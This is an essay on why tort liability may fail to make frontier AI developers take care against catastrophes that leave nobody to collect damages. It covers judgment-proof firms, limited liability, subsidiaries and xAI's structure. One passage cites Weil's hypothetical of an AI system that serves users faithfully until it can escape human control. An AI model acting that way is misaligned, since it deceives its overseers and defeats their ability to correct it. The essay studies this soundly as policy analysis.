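# Why AI developers may discount catastrophes that would leave nobody to collect damages

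## How liability is meant to deter harm, and where the argument says it fails

Liability law sets out when someone who causes harm must pay the person who suffers it. Its purposes include compensating victims and preventing accidents. Economists and legal scholars have studied the second purpose since about 1970. A company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to avoid causing it. That reason weakens when the damage could exceed what the company owns, because nobody can collect the difference even if a court orders the company to pay it. After a large enough disaster, there may also be no court left to order payment.

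Some writers on AI policy think this gap matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some experts believe such models could one day cause disasters that kill millions of people, or everyone. If a developer would never have to pay for the worst of these disasters, the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to spend money preventing them.

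### How the threat of paying produces care

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys the standard economic model. In its simplest form one actor's precautions affect the chance of an accident, and the victim can do nothing about it. Care is what the actor spends, in money or effort, to make an accident less likely or less severe. Write x for the amount of care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that amount, and L for the harm an accident would do. More care lowers p(x), though each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The total cost to society is

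x + p(x)L

and the best amount of care is the x that makes this sum smallest. At that point the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar.

As an invented example, suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm and a company that takes no care has a 5% chance of causing one. The expected harm is $50 million. Spending $10 million on safety cuts the chance to 2%, which lowers the total cost to society to $30 million, made up of $10 million spent on safety and $20 million of expected harm. Spending a second $10 million would cut the chance only to 1.5%, which reduces expected harm by just $5 million, so the company should stop after the first $10 million.

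Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for all of it, however careful they were. A company's expected cost is then the x it spends plus the p(x)L it expects to pay in damages, the same sum as before. The cheapest choice for the company is therefore also the best choice for society. Economists say the company internalises the harm, meaning it bears, and so takes into account, a cost that would otherwise fall on others. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

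Under negligence, the more common rule, whoever causes the harm pays only if they took less care than the law requires. If courts set the requirement at the best level, the company will meet it exactly, because spending less on care would expose it to damages and spending more would gain it nothing. So both rules produce the same level of care, a result Shavell credits to a 1973 paper by Brown.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how they affect the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity an actor undertakes rather than how carefully. In the example, $20 million of expected harm remains after the company has spent $10 million on care. Under strict liability the company also pays for that harm, so it goes ahead only if the activity is worth more than $30 million to it. Under negligence it has met the standard of care and owes nothing more, so it goes ahead if the activity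 is worth more than $10 million. It would therefore undertake an activity worth $15 million that costs society $30 million. This difference matters more when more harm remains after due care.

Weil, a law professor who works on AI, thinks in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts will probably not examine whether it was reasonable to train and deploy a poorly understood AI system. He compares this to a road accident case, where the court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip justified taking such a large car.

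Strict liability also requires courts to know less. To apply negligence, a court must work out the best level of care and compare the company's conduct with it, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm. Weil made a similar point in his interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He said the key advantage of liability over regulation is that nobody in government has to know which steps would make an AI system safe, because the companies have to find out for themselves.

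Liability deters harm properly only if damages match the harm. Zeckhauser (1996) illustrates this in *The Economics of Catastrophes* with the Exxon Valdez oil spill. If every shipper expects to pay $8 billion for a similar spill, and such a spill really does $8 billion of damage, shippers will make sound decisions about double hulls, routes and spare captains. They will take too many precautions if the true damage is lower, and too few if it is higher. American damages for deaths already tend to be too low because, as Weil told Filan, courts leave out what the life was worth to the person who died.

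### The argument in four premises

The argument about AI developers concerns a much larger shortfall, which arises when harm is uncollectable. Harm is uncollectable if nobody could enforce a full damages award, either because the payer is insolvent or because no claimants, courts or payer remain.

1. A developer takes care in proportion to the loss it expects to bear.
2. The law cannot add more to that loss than claimants could collect.
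3. In the worst outcomes claimants could collect little or nothing.
4. No other motive makes up the difference.

The developer therefore takes too little care against the worst outcomes, meaning less than the x that minimises x + p(x)L. It could spend heavily on safety and still fall short of that amount.

Premise 1 comes from the model, although "in proportion" is loose, because care rises with the expected loss but not at a fixed rate. The premise also concerns the loss that the developer *expects*, so a developer that wrongly believes its system is harmless will take too little care, however much it could pay. Filan put this to Weil, who called it a fair criticism of liability on its own and answered that compulsory insurance would bring in an insurer who judges the risk more cautiously. But the argument describes a separate problem, which would arise even if every developer estimated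 p(x) perfectly.

Premise 2 is almost a matter of arithmetic when applied to damages. It doesn't cover non-monetary penalties such as prison, but a catastrophe that closed the courts would end those too. It also depends on payment coming after the catastrophe, which some reformers want to change by charging developers earlier, through extra damages in smaller incidents or through fees.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the hardest to establish. Weil accepts that the people who run an AI company would die in an extinction along with everyone else, but he replies that they care far less about their own deaths than they should about the deaths of eight billion people. He gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. By Filan's rough figure, American regulators value a life at $10 million. Eight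 billion lives are then worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion, against an expected gain of $50 billion. The bet is bad for the world, even without counting future generations. But a company with assets of $100 billion would put its own expected financial loss at $100,000. That figure omits how much the company's leaders would give up to stay alive, and premise 4 holds only if that amount is small as well.

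Concern for reputation could also motivate care, but it works badly for rare events. Zeckhauser imagines an employer whose workplace has a 0.001 probability of disaster when it should have had 0.0001. Disaster is unlikely at either level, so outsiders can learn little about the employer's safety from its record.

Even if all four premises hold, the shortfall need not affect every kind of precaution equally. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that where catastrophic but survivable risks are correlated with existential ones, reducing the first should reduce the second. A developer that guards against large insurable accidents for financial reasons may therefore also reduce the risk of the worst ones. The argument for a shortfall is strongest for precautions that help only in the worst case. Weil describes an AI system that serves its users faithfully until it sees a chance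 to escape human control. Such a system might cause no smaller accidents, and a developer worried only about collectable damages would then have no reason to look for it.

### Three thresholds

Premise 3 covers three situations that writers often treat as one. In the first, the harm exceeds the firm's assets, so the firm is judgment-proof: it cannot pay in full the damages for which a court could hold it liable. This can happen even when the harm is ordinary. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem among companies that sell AI legal services, many of which are young and short of money, and cites Shavell's point that a party will disregard any liability beyond its assets. Victims of bad legal advice are still alive and able to sue, but the company cannot pay them in full.

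A second threshold is the point at which harm exceeds what insurers can pay. Since a firm can buy cover for more than it owns, this threshold can be much higher than the first. Nobody knows exactly where it is. Weil told Filan that policies usually max out at around $10 billion, which by Filan's estimate would cover about 1,000 deaths but not 10,000. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* assumes that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of about $20 billion in harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, had assumed a limit of $1 trillion. The highest of these figures is a hundred times the lowest, which is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

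Insurance works by spreading losses, so there must be a limit to the losses it can cover. Zeckhauser distinguishes diversifiable risks, which are large for one person but small relative to the whole economy, from generic risks, which are so large that they affect everyone even after being spread. His examples of generic risks include nuclear war.

Beyond the third threshold, as in human extinction, no claimants, courts or defendant remain. As Weil notes, a catastrophe well short of extinction could still disrupt society so badly that the legal system stopped working. It could also destroy the developer, its insurers and all their assets.

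An uninsured developer's legal cost rises with the harm up to the first threshold, then stays level at the value of everything the developer owns. Weil gives the example of a system that kills one million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, after which further harm is "irrelevant to their financial interests". The company still has a strong reason to avoid the accident, but no financial reason to care whether it kills one million people or ten million. Past the third threshold the legal cost drops to zero, so the company in the model minimises x alone and chooses x = 0.

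Weil's phrase "practically non-compensable" covers harm beyond the second or third threshold, but not harm that exceeds a firm's own assets and that insurers could still pay for. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) distinguishes only between insurable risks, which ordinary damages can make developers internalise, and uninsurable risks, which they cannot. That is enough for Weil's purposes, since he has one remedy in mind for all uninsurable risks. It hides a practical difference between the second and third thresholds, though. A government might raise the second by backing the insurers, but money set aside in advance cannot make a judgment collectable when nobody survives to collect it.

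### From nuclear war to AI

In 1996, Zeckhauser raised the extreme case of nuclear war, which he called the "quintessential man-made catastrophe." He said that none of the usual mechanisms for mitigating catastrophes, such as insurance or a liability system, would have worked. His evidence is a footnote about his job at an insurance company in the early 1960s. The company understood that it would pay nothing on its policies after a significant war, because the assets behind them would be gone, and it decided not to write this into its contracts. He gives no separate reason why liability would fail, though a plaintiff would also have found no assets to collect. The example shows how a promise to pay can become worthless, but not how a firm would behave as a result, since governments, not companies, fight nuclear wars.

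The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2005) discussed public neglect of catastrophic risks in a review of Richard Posner's *Catastrophe*. He used the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons", a play on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource by each taking too much of it. As a forest or fishery shrinks, people see warning signs, such as rising prices, and institutions have time to respond. The catastrophes Posner wrote about may come without such warning, in a single, annihilating event.

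*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) develops its title phrase into a theory of why societies mismanage rare catastrophic risks. One cause it names is underdeterrence, which in the economics of law means that the expected penalty is too weak to produce the best level of care. The other two causes Wiener singles out are psychological. Under the "unavailability heuristic", people overlook dangers of which they can recall no example, and under "mass numbing", their concern fails to keep pace with the number of victims. Wiener holds that the best reason to take precautions in advance is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. Liability also depends on experience, because companies learn from past judgments what a similar accident would cost them, and a catastrophe with no survivors would produce no judgment.

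The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to AI in *Foom Liability*, a blog post about systems that rapidly improve themselves and escape their owners' control. Weil developed the idea into a full legal proposal in January 2024.

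## The judgment-proof problem: harm larger than the injurer's assets

Economists were studying injurers who cannot pay for the harm they cause decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. Summers published a model in 1983, and most later work starts from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell's examples of accidents that could ruin even a large company include drugs with harmful side effects, oil spills and releases of radioactive material.

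### How limited assets reduce care

As before, x is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the harm it would do. Let y stand for the injurer's assets. Under strict liability, an injurer with assets below L loses everything it owns if there is an accident, and no more than that. It therefore chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x)y

instead of x + p(x)L. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000, who would treat an accident that made them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that made them liable for $30,000.

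Each dollar spent on care slightly reduces the chance of an accident. To society, that reduction is worth its size multiplied by the harm, L, but to the injurer it is worth only its size multiplied by the injurer's assets, y. Since each further dollar reduces the chance by less than the one before, the injurer stops spending too soon. The fewer assets it has, the sooner it stops, and if its assets are low enough, it takes no care at all.

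Limited assets distort the activity level in the same way. The injurer goes ahead with any activity worth more to it than x + p(x)y, although the cost to society is x + p(x)L. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant that could cause losses in the billions. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely. It also has little reason to insure itself, because part of the premium would cover losses it would otherwise never have to pay.

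### A worked example

Take an invented firm that is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average result and not about how widely the results could vary. It operates under strict liability, and an accident would do $1,000 billion of harm. With x in billions of dollars, the chance of an accident is

p(x) = 0.02 × exp(−x/2)

so a firm that takes no care has a 2% chance of an accident, and every $1.4 billion it spends cuts the chance in half.

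The firm stops spending when the last dollar reduces its own expected loss by exactly one dollar. With y at stake, also in billions, this happens where 0.01 × exp(−x/2) × y = 1, or

x = 2 ln(y/100)

for any y above 100. If y is 100 or less, even the first dollar of care saves the firm no more than a dollar, so it spends nothing. The table shows the results for three levels of assets, with all amounts in billions of dollars.

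| Firm's assets | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Firm's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.2% | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 1% | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 2% | 20 | 2 |

The best level of care costs $4.6 billion, which the firm with $200 billion could easily afford, but the firm spends only $1.4 billion. Spending the other $3.2 billion would reduce expected harm by $8 billion but the firm's own expected payment by only $1.6 billion, so the firm doesn't spend it. The firm would also take on any project worth more than $3.4 billion to it, which is its $1.4 billion of care plus its expected payment of $2 billion. At that level of care, the project costs society $11.4 billion in care and expected harm.

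Now suppose the accident would kill everyone, a harm that Filan roughly values at $80 quadrillion. The best level of care rises to about $27 billion, which would cut the chance of an accident to about one in 40 million. Yet the firm with $200 billion still spends $1.4 billion and the firm with $100 billion still spends nothing, because their spending does not depend on L. This assumes that the owners still count the loss of their assets, even though no court would be left to take them. A different p(x) would change the amounts, but the firms would still leave L out of their calculations.

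### Why negligence works at lower asset levels

Under negligence, a firm that takes enough care avoids liability altogether, whereas under strict liability, taking care only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay. Shavell shows that the stronger incentive under negligence keeps some firms careful even though they could not pay for the harm in full.

Suppose courts in the example require firms to spend $4.6 billion on care. Under strict liability, a firm with $400 billion would spend only $2.8 billion on care and expect to pay another $2 billion in damages, for a total of $4.8 billion. Under negligence, it would meet the standard because spending $4.6 billion on care costs less. A firm with $200 billion would ignore the standard because doing so costs only $3.4 billion, and would spend $1.4 billion on care, as it would under strict liability. Firms start to comply with the negligence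 standard when their assets reach about $368 billion, whereas strict liability produces the best level of care only when assets reach $1,000 billion.

Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, found that negligence keeps this advantage when care costs money rather than effort. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found the opposite, but under a different version of negligence. Friehe (2007) points out in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* that MacMinn's rule makes careless injurers liable only for the harm their carelessness caused. An injurer therefore saves much less by meeting the standard.

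Courts could also get a poor firm to take more care by lowering the standard of care. If they required $3.3 billion of spending on care, the firm with $200 billion in assets would comply, because ignoring the standard would cost it $3.4 billion. Its spending on care would more than double. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) cites a similar formal result, that the best standard for an injurer who may be insolvent can be lower than for a solvent one.

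None of this helps much with the largest harms. In the example, a firm will meet the best standard only if its assets are at least about 37% of the harm, however large the harm is. For the $80 quadrillion catastrophe, that would be about $29 quadrillion. No standard could make the firm with $200 billion spend more than $3.4 billion of the $27 billion needed, because beyond that point the firm would find it cheaper to be negligent and risk losing everything.

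### Spending money that creditors would have taken

Shavell assumed that care takes effort, as attentive driving does, but doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. Companies mostly pay for care with money. In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, Beard (1990) showed that when care costs money, Shavell's result under strict liability can change, and an injurer who might go bankrupt may take either too little care or too much.

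The reason is that money spent on safety is no longer there for victims to claim. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, it would have lost that money anyway. A dollar of care therefore costs the firm a full dollar only if no accident happens, and Miceli and Segerson work out the effective price as 1 − p(x) dollars. The firm now minimises

x + p(x)(y − x)

and if the chance of an accident were 50%, it would get its care at half price. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest call this discount a precaution subsidy, paid for by the victims through lower compensation. When a firm's assets are close to the harm it might do, the discount can outweigh the missing liability and push care above the best level.

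For rare accidents, though, the discount almost disappears. A dollar of care costs the firm 98 cents when the chance of an accident is 2%, and 99.8 cents when it is 0.2%. In the worked example, the firm with $200 billion would spend about $6 million more than the $1.4 billion it spent before. The firm with $100 billion would spend $39 million instead of nothing, which still leaves an accident risk of almost 2%. Some firms with assets around $1,000 billion would overspend on care, but by no more than about $4 million.

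Other economists have reached similar conclusions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that the effect matters less when harm is less likely, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* infers that the effect would not help with catastrophic tail risks. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, found that excess care requires quite specific assumptions and is probably too small to matter even then.

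Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) raise a more basic objection in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*. They argue that a firm run for its shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it for accident victims to claim. Every dollar spent on care would then be a dollar less for shareholders, whether or not an accident followed, so the firm would bear the full cost of care. Their argument covers firms financed entirely by shareholders, and a company that reinvests all its earnings doesn't behave this way. But even that company's discount on care is no larger than its chance of an accident.

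van 't Veld and colleagues add that the discount depends on how long a firm commits itself to one level of care. An accident is much less likely in a day than in a year, so a firm that can revise its spending every day pays nearly the full price for each day's care.

### Precautions that limit the damage

All the results so far concern care that makes an accident less likely. Some precautions, such as lifeboats, only make it less severe. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest found that an injurer who would be insolvent after an accident spends nothing on such precautions.

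They illustrate this with an injurer who has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of causing harm of 120. If the injurer cuts back on care so that the chance doubles to 20%, expected harm rises from 12 to 24 and its expected payment rises from 10 to 20, so the injurer bears most of the increase. If it cuts back so that the harm doubles to 240, expected harm again rises from 12 to 24, but its expected payment stays at 10 and victims bear the whole increase.

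A firm may skip such precautions even when they would keep it solvent after an accident. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance of an accident that does $1,000 billion of harm, and $1 billion of emergency equipment would limit the harm to $300 billion. The equipment is worth buying, since it reduces expected harm by $1.4 billion. A firm with assets of $700 billion could pay for the remaining harm. But if it buys the equipment, its expected cost is $1.6 billion, the $1 billion price plus $0.6 billion in expected damages. If it buys nothing, it expects to lose only 0.2% of $700 billion, or $1.4 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's formula implies that the firm will buy the equipment only if its assets are at least $800 billion, which is the remaining harm ($300 billion) plus the price of the equipment divided by the chance of an accident ($500 billion).

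This can lead to a second kind of excessive care. A shipping company that has decided to do without lifeboats would lose everything in an accident, so it may buy more radar than is best for society. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest stress that firms can overspend in this way even when an accident is very unlikely. In their model, though, a firm does so only if its assets exceed the harm that would remain after the best precautions. A firm with fewer assets spends nothing on limiting the damage and, apart from any precaution subsidy, too little on preventing the accident. No company has enough assets to cover the harm that would remain from a catastrophe that kills millions, even after good emergency planning.

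Many precautions, such as driving slowly, make an accident both less likely and less severe. For these, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest found that an injurer can take too much care only if the last dollar spent reduces the size of the harm by less than a dollar. When the harm runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, the last dollar spent on a precaution that noticeably reduces its size will reduce it by at least a dollar, so too much care is not possible.

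### Injurers who dislike risk

The worked example assumed a risk-neutral firm. A risk-averse injurer gives a possible large loss more weight than its expected value, because each dollar matters more to it when it has fewer left. Friehe shows that some risk-averse injurers who could not pay full damages take more care than some richer injurers who could.

An injurer that an accident would ruin has more to lose as its assets grow, so it takes more care. An injurer that could pay the damages and have money left over finds the same loss easier to bear as it gets richer, so it may take less care. In Friehe's numerical example, the harm is 10, and injurers with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than those with assets of 15.6 or more.

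The reversal occurs only among injurers whose assets are below the harm but close to it. A firm whose assets equal a thousandth of the harm it could do is far below that range. Risk aversion can still lead such a firm to take more care than a risk-neutral one, to avoid losing everything. But like the risk-neutral firm, it takes the same care whether the accident would do twice or a million times the harm it could pay for, because it ends up with nothing either way. Economists also usually treat companies as risk-neutral, so the result fits an individual owner better than a large corporation.

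### The survival motive

Shavell notes that a firm has more at stake, and takes more care, if its earnings from a risky activity would go to the victims along with its existing assets. For example, if the firm with $200 billion in assets stood to earn $50 billion from the activity, it would spend $1.8 billion on care instead of $1.4 billion.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric (2017) that also counts future profits. When a firm becomes insolvent, its owners lose those profits too, whether the firm closes or its creditors take it over. The wish to keep them is the firm's survival motive. If future profits are large and the main threat to the firm is a ruinous damages award, the firm may take even more care than one that could pay in full.

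This motive can be strong. In the worked example, suppose the firm with $200 billion in assets also expects future profits worth $300 billion today. An accident would then cost its owners $500 billion, so they spend $3.2 billion on care instead of $1.4 billion, and the chance of an accident falls to 0.4%. If the firm's future profits were worth $1,800 billion, it would spend $6 billion, well above the best level of $4.6 billion.

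Of the results that weigh against Shavell, this one matters most for catastrophes because it doesn't weaken as accidents become rarer. A valuable enough company could take good care against an accident that would do several times more harm than its present assets could cover. But it would still have no reason to take more care against extinction than against an ordinary bankruptcy. With future profits of $1,800 billion, the firm spends the same $6 billion, although the best level of care would cost $27 billion.

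The survival motive can also work against safety, because a firm that spends too much on care may fail commercially and lose its future profits. Evans and Gilpatric found that when this is the greater danger, the firm takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts. In the example of the firm with future profits worth $300 billion, if each $1 billion spent on care raises the chance of commercial failure by one percentage point, the owners lose another $3 billion in expected profits. Each dollar of care then costs them four dollars, so they cut their spending to about $0.4 billion. The chance of an accident rises to 1.6%, compared with 1% if the firm had no future profits to protect.

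Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, where care adds to costs without attracting customers. Making a product safer for its buyers may increase profits, in which case seeking profit would also encourage care. They also assumed that a firm's profits cluster around a single most likely level. They acknowledge that this assumption may not suit a firm launching a major new product that could either succeed or fail outright. Such a firm's level of care may rise and fall irregularly as its assets grow.

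Whether a firm worries more about causing a disaster or running out of money depends on how likely each one is. A firm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the first and a one-in-ten chance of the second will usually worry more about the money. There is some sign of this among polluters. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) found that American firms' releases of water pollutants above their permitted limits increased by 50% as the firms approached bankruptcy. The survival motive is therefore most likely to improve safety in a profitable firm with little to fear from its competitors, and most likely to reduce it in a firm that is short of cash.

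## Limited liability, subsidiaries and bankruptcy-remote companies

The models above take an injurer's assets as given. In practice, a company has some control over how much of its wealth accident victims could reach, and can reduce that amount without becoming poorer.

A person or company is judgment-proof when it does not have enough assets to pay the damages it owes. Limited liability is a rule about who must pay, under which shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. Corporate structure is the way a business chooses to divide its assets and activities among legally separate companies. A person with $30,000 can be judgment-proof without owning a company, and a company with $200 billion can pay for almost any accident even though its shareholders have limited liability.

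A business can use limited liability to make itself judgment-proof. Suppose a company with $100 billion moves a dangerous project into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns, and gives the subsidiary $1 billion. If the project does $50 billion of harm, the victims can collect only $1 billion. The parent company could have paid them in full, but the law treats it as a shareholder, so it loses only what it put in.

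### Why a share pays off like an option

Shareholders receive whatever remains after a company has paid its lenders and anyone it has injured. If v is the value of everything the company has, D is its debt to lenders and L is the harm it must pay for, shareholders receive

max(v − D − L, 0)

which means v − D − L or zero, whichever is larger. Limited liability is the reason the amount cannot fall below zero. Economists compare a share to a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a fixed price. The holder gains as the market price rises above the fixed price, and simply doesn't buy if it falls below. Shareholders likewise keep all the gains once the company has paid its debts, and can walk away if it owes more than it has.

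A hypothetical project has a 99% chance of earning $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. Its expected gain is $9.9 billion and its expected harm is $10 billion, so society loses $0.1 billion on average. Shareholders with $100 billion at stake have the same expected gain but an expected loss of only $1 billion, which leaves them $8.9 billion ahead. If the project sits in a subsidiary holding $1 billion, their expected net gain rises to $9.89 billion. Only shareholders with more than $990 billion at stake would turn the project down.

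Putting the project in the subsidiary greatly reduces how much the company will spend on safety, though it barely affects whether the project goes ahead. Suppose engineers could remove the risk, so that the project earned $10 billion for certain. Removing the risk would be worth $10.1 billion to society and $1.1 billion to shareholders with $100 billion at stake, but only $0.11 billion to shareholders if the project were in the subsidiary. A company that would otherwise have bought a $1 billion safeguard will therefore not buy it once the project is in the subsidiary. A study of American industrial polluters by the economists Akey and Appel suggests that some real companies respond this way.

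### Risk-shifting and gambling near insolvency

An option is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain, because its holder benefits from better results and doesn't suffer from worse ones. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, applied this to companies that borrow. Once a company has its loan, its shareholders may gain by switching to a riskier project, even one that is worse on average, because the lenders bear part of any loss. Economists call this risk-shifting.

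Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and owes lenders $90 million. If it plays safe, its shareholders keep $10 million. It could instead take a gamble with equal chances of leaving it with $130 million or $50 million. The gamble loses $10 million on average, but it gives shareholders an even chance of keeping $40 million, or $20 million on average. The amount lenders can expect to get back falls from $90 million to $70 million.

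The temptation is greater when a company is close to insolvency. If its assets had already fallen to $85 million, playing safe would leave shareholders with nothing, so they would prefer any gamble that might raise the assets above $90 million. Similarly, a company that is running out of money might release a poorly tested product because success could save it, and if there is an accident, the shareholders lose a company that was about to fail anyway.

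Managers, who usually make these decisions, may be more cautious than shareholders. *Corporate Financial Structure and Managerial Incentives* points out that they lose the benefits of their position when the company goes bankrupt. But their caution protects accident victims only if an accident is the main threat to their jobs. Managers who expect the company to run out of cash next month have the same reason to gamble as its shareholders.

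### Lenders can charge for risk, but accident victims cannot

Lenders know about risk-shifting, so they can demand higher interest or write limits on the company's behaviour into the loan. The company then bears much of the cost of its own riskiness. A pedestrian hit by a taxi, however, never agreed to any terms with the taxi company. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005; journal version 2008) analyses how companies can exploit this difference between lenders and accident victims.

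Their opening example is New York City, where taxi and livery-car accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s. Most taxis carried minimal insurance. A medallion, the licence needed to run a taxi, was worth about $275,000, but owners had often borrowed so much against their medallions that little remained for victims to claim. Owners of large fleets also split them among companies with two or three medallions each. A jury awarded $3.2 million to one man left permanently disabled, but he had to settle for $132,000. These cases show that victims could not collect in full, but they do not show that the owners' finances caused the rise in accidents.

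Che and Spier then work through a simplified taxi business. An owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and earns another $200 from driving. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. A precaution that costs the owner $18 in effort would cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. The precaution is well worth taking because it reduces expected harm by $100. The owner, however, compares the $18 with a tenth of what an accident would cost the owner personally, which depends on the loan.

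| Terms of the loan | Victim could collect | Owner would lose | Does the owner take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, lender paid before the victim | $200 | $200 | Yes |
| $300, lender paid after the victim | $500 | $167 | No |
| $300, lender liable for all the harm | $1,000 | $100 | No |
| $500, lender paid before the victim | $0 | $0 | No |

In this example, a senior lender, who is paid before other claimants, is sure to recover the $300 by taking the medallion and so charges no interest. A lender who is paid after the victim would lose the money in an accident and so asks for $333 back. The higher repayment leaves the owner with less to lose, and too little reason to take the precaution. Making the lender liable for the harm raises the repayment to $400 and weakens the owner's incentive further. For a loan of a given size, then, the owner takes the most care when the lender is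 senior, which is also the arrangement that pays victims least.

But the owner chooses how much to borrow. By borrowing $500 against both the medallion and the future earnings, and spending the extra $200 at once, the owner leaves nothing for a victim to take. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned in 1996 that techniques like this were destroying the liability system. A critic, Schwarcz, replied that borrowing against an asset only exchanges it for cash, which victims can also claim. Che and Spier answer that a company can get rid of the cash before an accident by paying dividends, buying back shares or raising salaries. In their model, an owner who can do this cheaply enough borrows up to the full value of the business and takes no care to prevent accidents. This can happen even when the business could otherwise have paid for any harm it might do.

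If the firm with $200 billion in the earlier example took out a $100 billion senior loan and paid the money to its shareholders, its spending on care would fall from $1.4 billion to nothing, and the chance of an accident would double.

Under Che and Spier's preferred remedy, senior lenders would be paid before victims only up to the amount the business needs, which is $300 for the taxi owner. Any further borrowing would be repaid only after victims were compensated, so it would no longer shield assets from their claims. *Strategic judgment proofing* (2006), a later version of the paper, renames this the Limited Seniority Rule. The rule stops a company from making itself more judgment-proof but cannot give it more assets, so the taxi owner still has only $200 to lose from an accident that does $1,000 of harm.

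### What "bankruptcy-remote" means

A bankruptcy-remote entity is a company set up so that it is unlikely to go bankrupt and its assets are protected from another company's bankruptcy. For example, an oil company might sell the future income from some of its reserves to a separate company, which pays with money raised from investors. If the oil company later goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot claim that income, because the oil company no longer owns it. The separate company is unlikely to go bankrupt because its founding documents usually forbid it to run other businesses or take on other debts.

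A bankruptcy-remote entity holds valuable assets and little risk, and it shields those assets from another company's creditors. People sometimes also use the term for a subsidiary that carries out a dangerous activity, but a thinly funded subsidiary of this kind is almost the opposite. It holds a large risk and few assets, is very likely to go bankrupt after an accident, and shields its parent from the victims' claims.

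The two arrangements also rest on different legal protections. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006) observe that scholars have concentrated on limited liability, which protects a company's owners from the company's creditors. They study what they call entity shielding, which protects a company's assets from its owners' creditors.

A business can use both protections at once by having one company own the valuable equipment and lease it to another, which runs the dangerous operation and has little that victims could take. Che and Spier treat a parent that leases assets to its subsidiary as equivalent to a senior lender, since the assets stay out of the subsidiary's bankruptcy. An AI developer could in principle arrange its data centres this way, but it would find it harder to protect its future profits, which a serious accident might destroy no matter which company owned the computers. The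 developer would therefore still have a motive to avoid accidents that threatened its survival, unless the group had other profitable businesses to fall back on.

### Separate companies among AI developers

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is the best-documented case of a frontier AI developer kept in a separate company. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) reported that Musk kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary so that its debts and legal liabilities stayed separate from SpaceX's. Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the deal, and TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) warned that outsiders had only indirect or speculative information about the deal's structure. SpaceX's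 first filing to go public also described xAI as a subsidiary, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) combines the two companies' financial results, but combined accounts do not make a parent liable for its subsidiary's debts.

The structure reportedly avoided early repayment of xAI's debts, let xAI's shareholders defer tax and helped protect SpaceX from investigations and lawsuits, such as a European investigation into sexualised deepfakes made with Grok. No published account gives limiting liability for a catastrophe as a reason, and no frontier AI developer is documented to have set up a separate company for that purpose. xAI, valued at $250 billion, is also not a thinly funded subsidiary. Still, if courts upheld the separation between the companies,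 victims of an accident at xAI could not collect damages from SpaceX's other businesses, which made up four-fifths of the group's value at the time of the deal.

xAI's bonds also show how lenders protect themselves. In 2025 it had to offer a yield of 12.5% to borrow $3 billion for five years. The bonds' price rose after news of the merger because of SpaceX's stronger finances, even though the structure kept xAI's debts separate. Investors apparently thought SpaceX would support its subsidiary by choice. It would have much less reason to do so if xAI owed hundreds of billions of dollars to accident victims.

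### The case for limited liability, and companies run by AI agents

Limited liability makes it easier for companies to raise money, although some reformers would remove it for the most dangerous activities. Someone with $1 million in savings can put $10,000 into each of a hundred companies and know that no single failure will cost more than $10,000. If any of the hundred could take everything the investor owned, the investor would have to watch all their managers closely or stay out. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) argued in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* that investors with limited losses spend less on protecting their positions. Large, uncertain ventures, including useful ones, can then raise money from people who don't want to supervise them.

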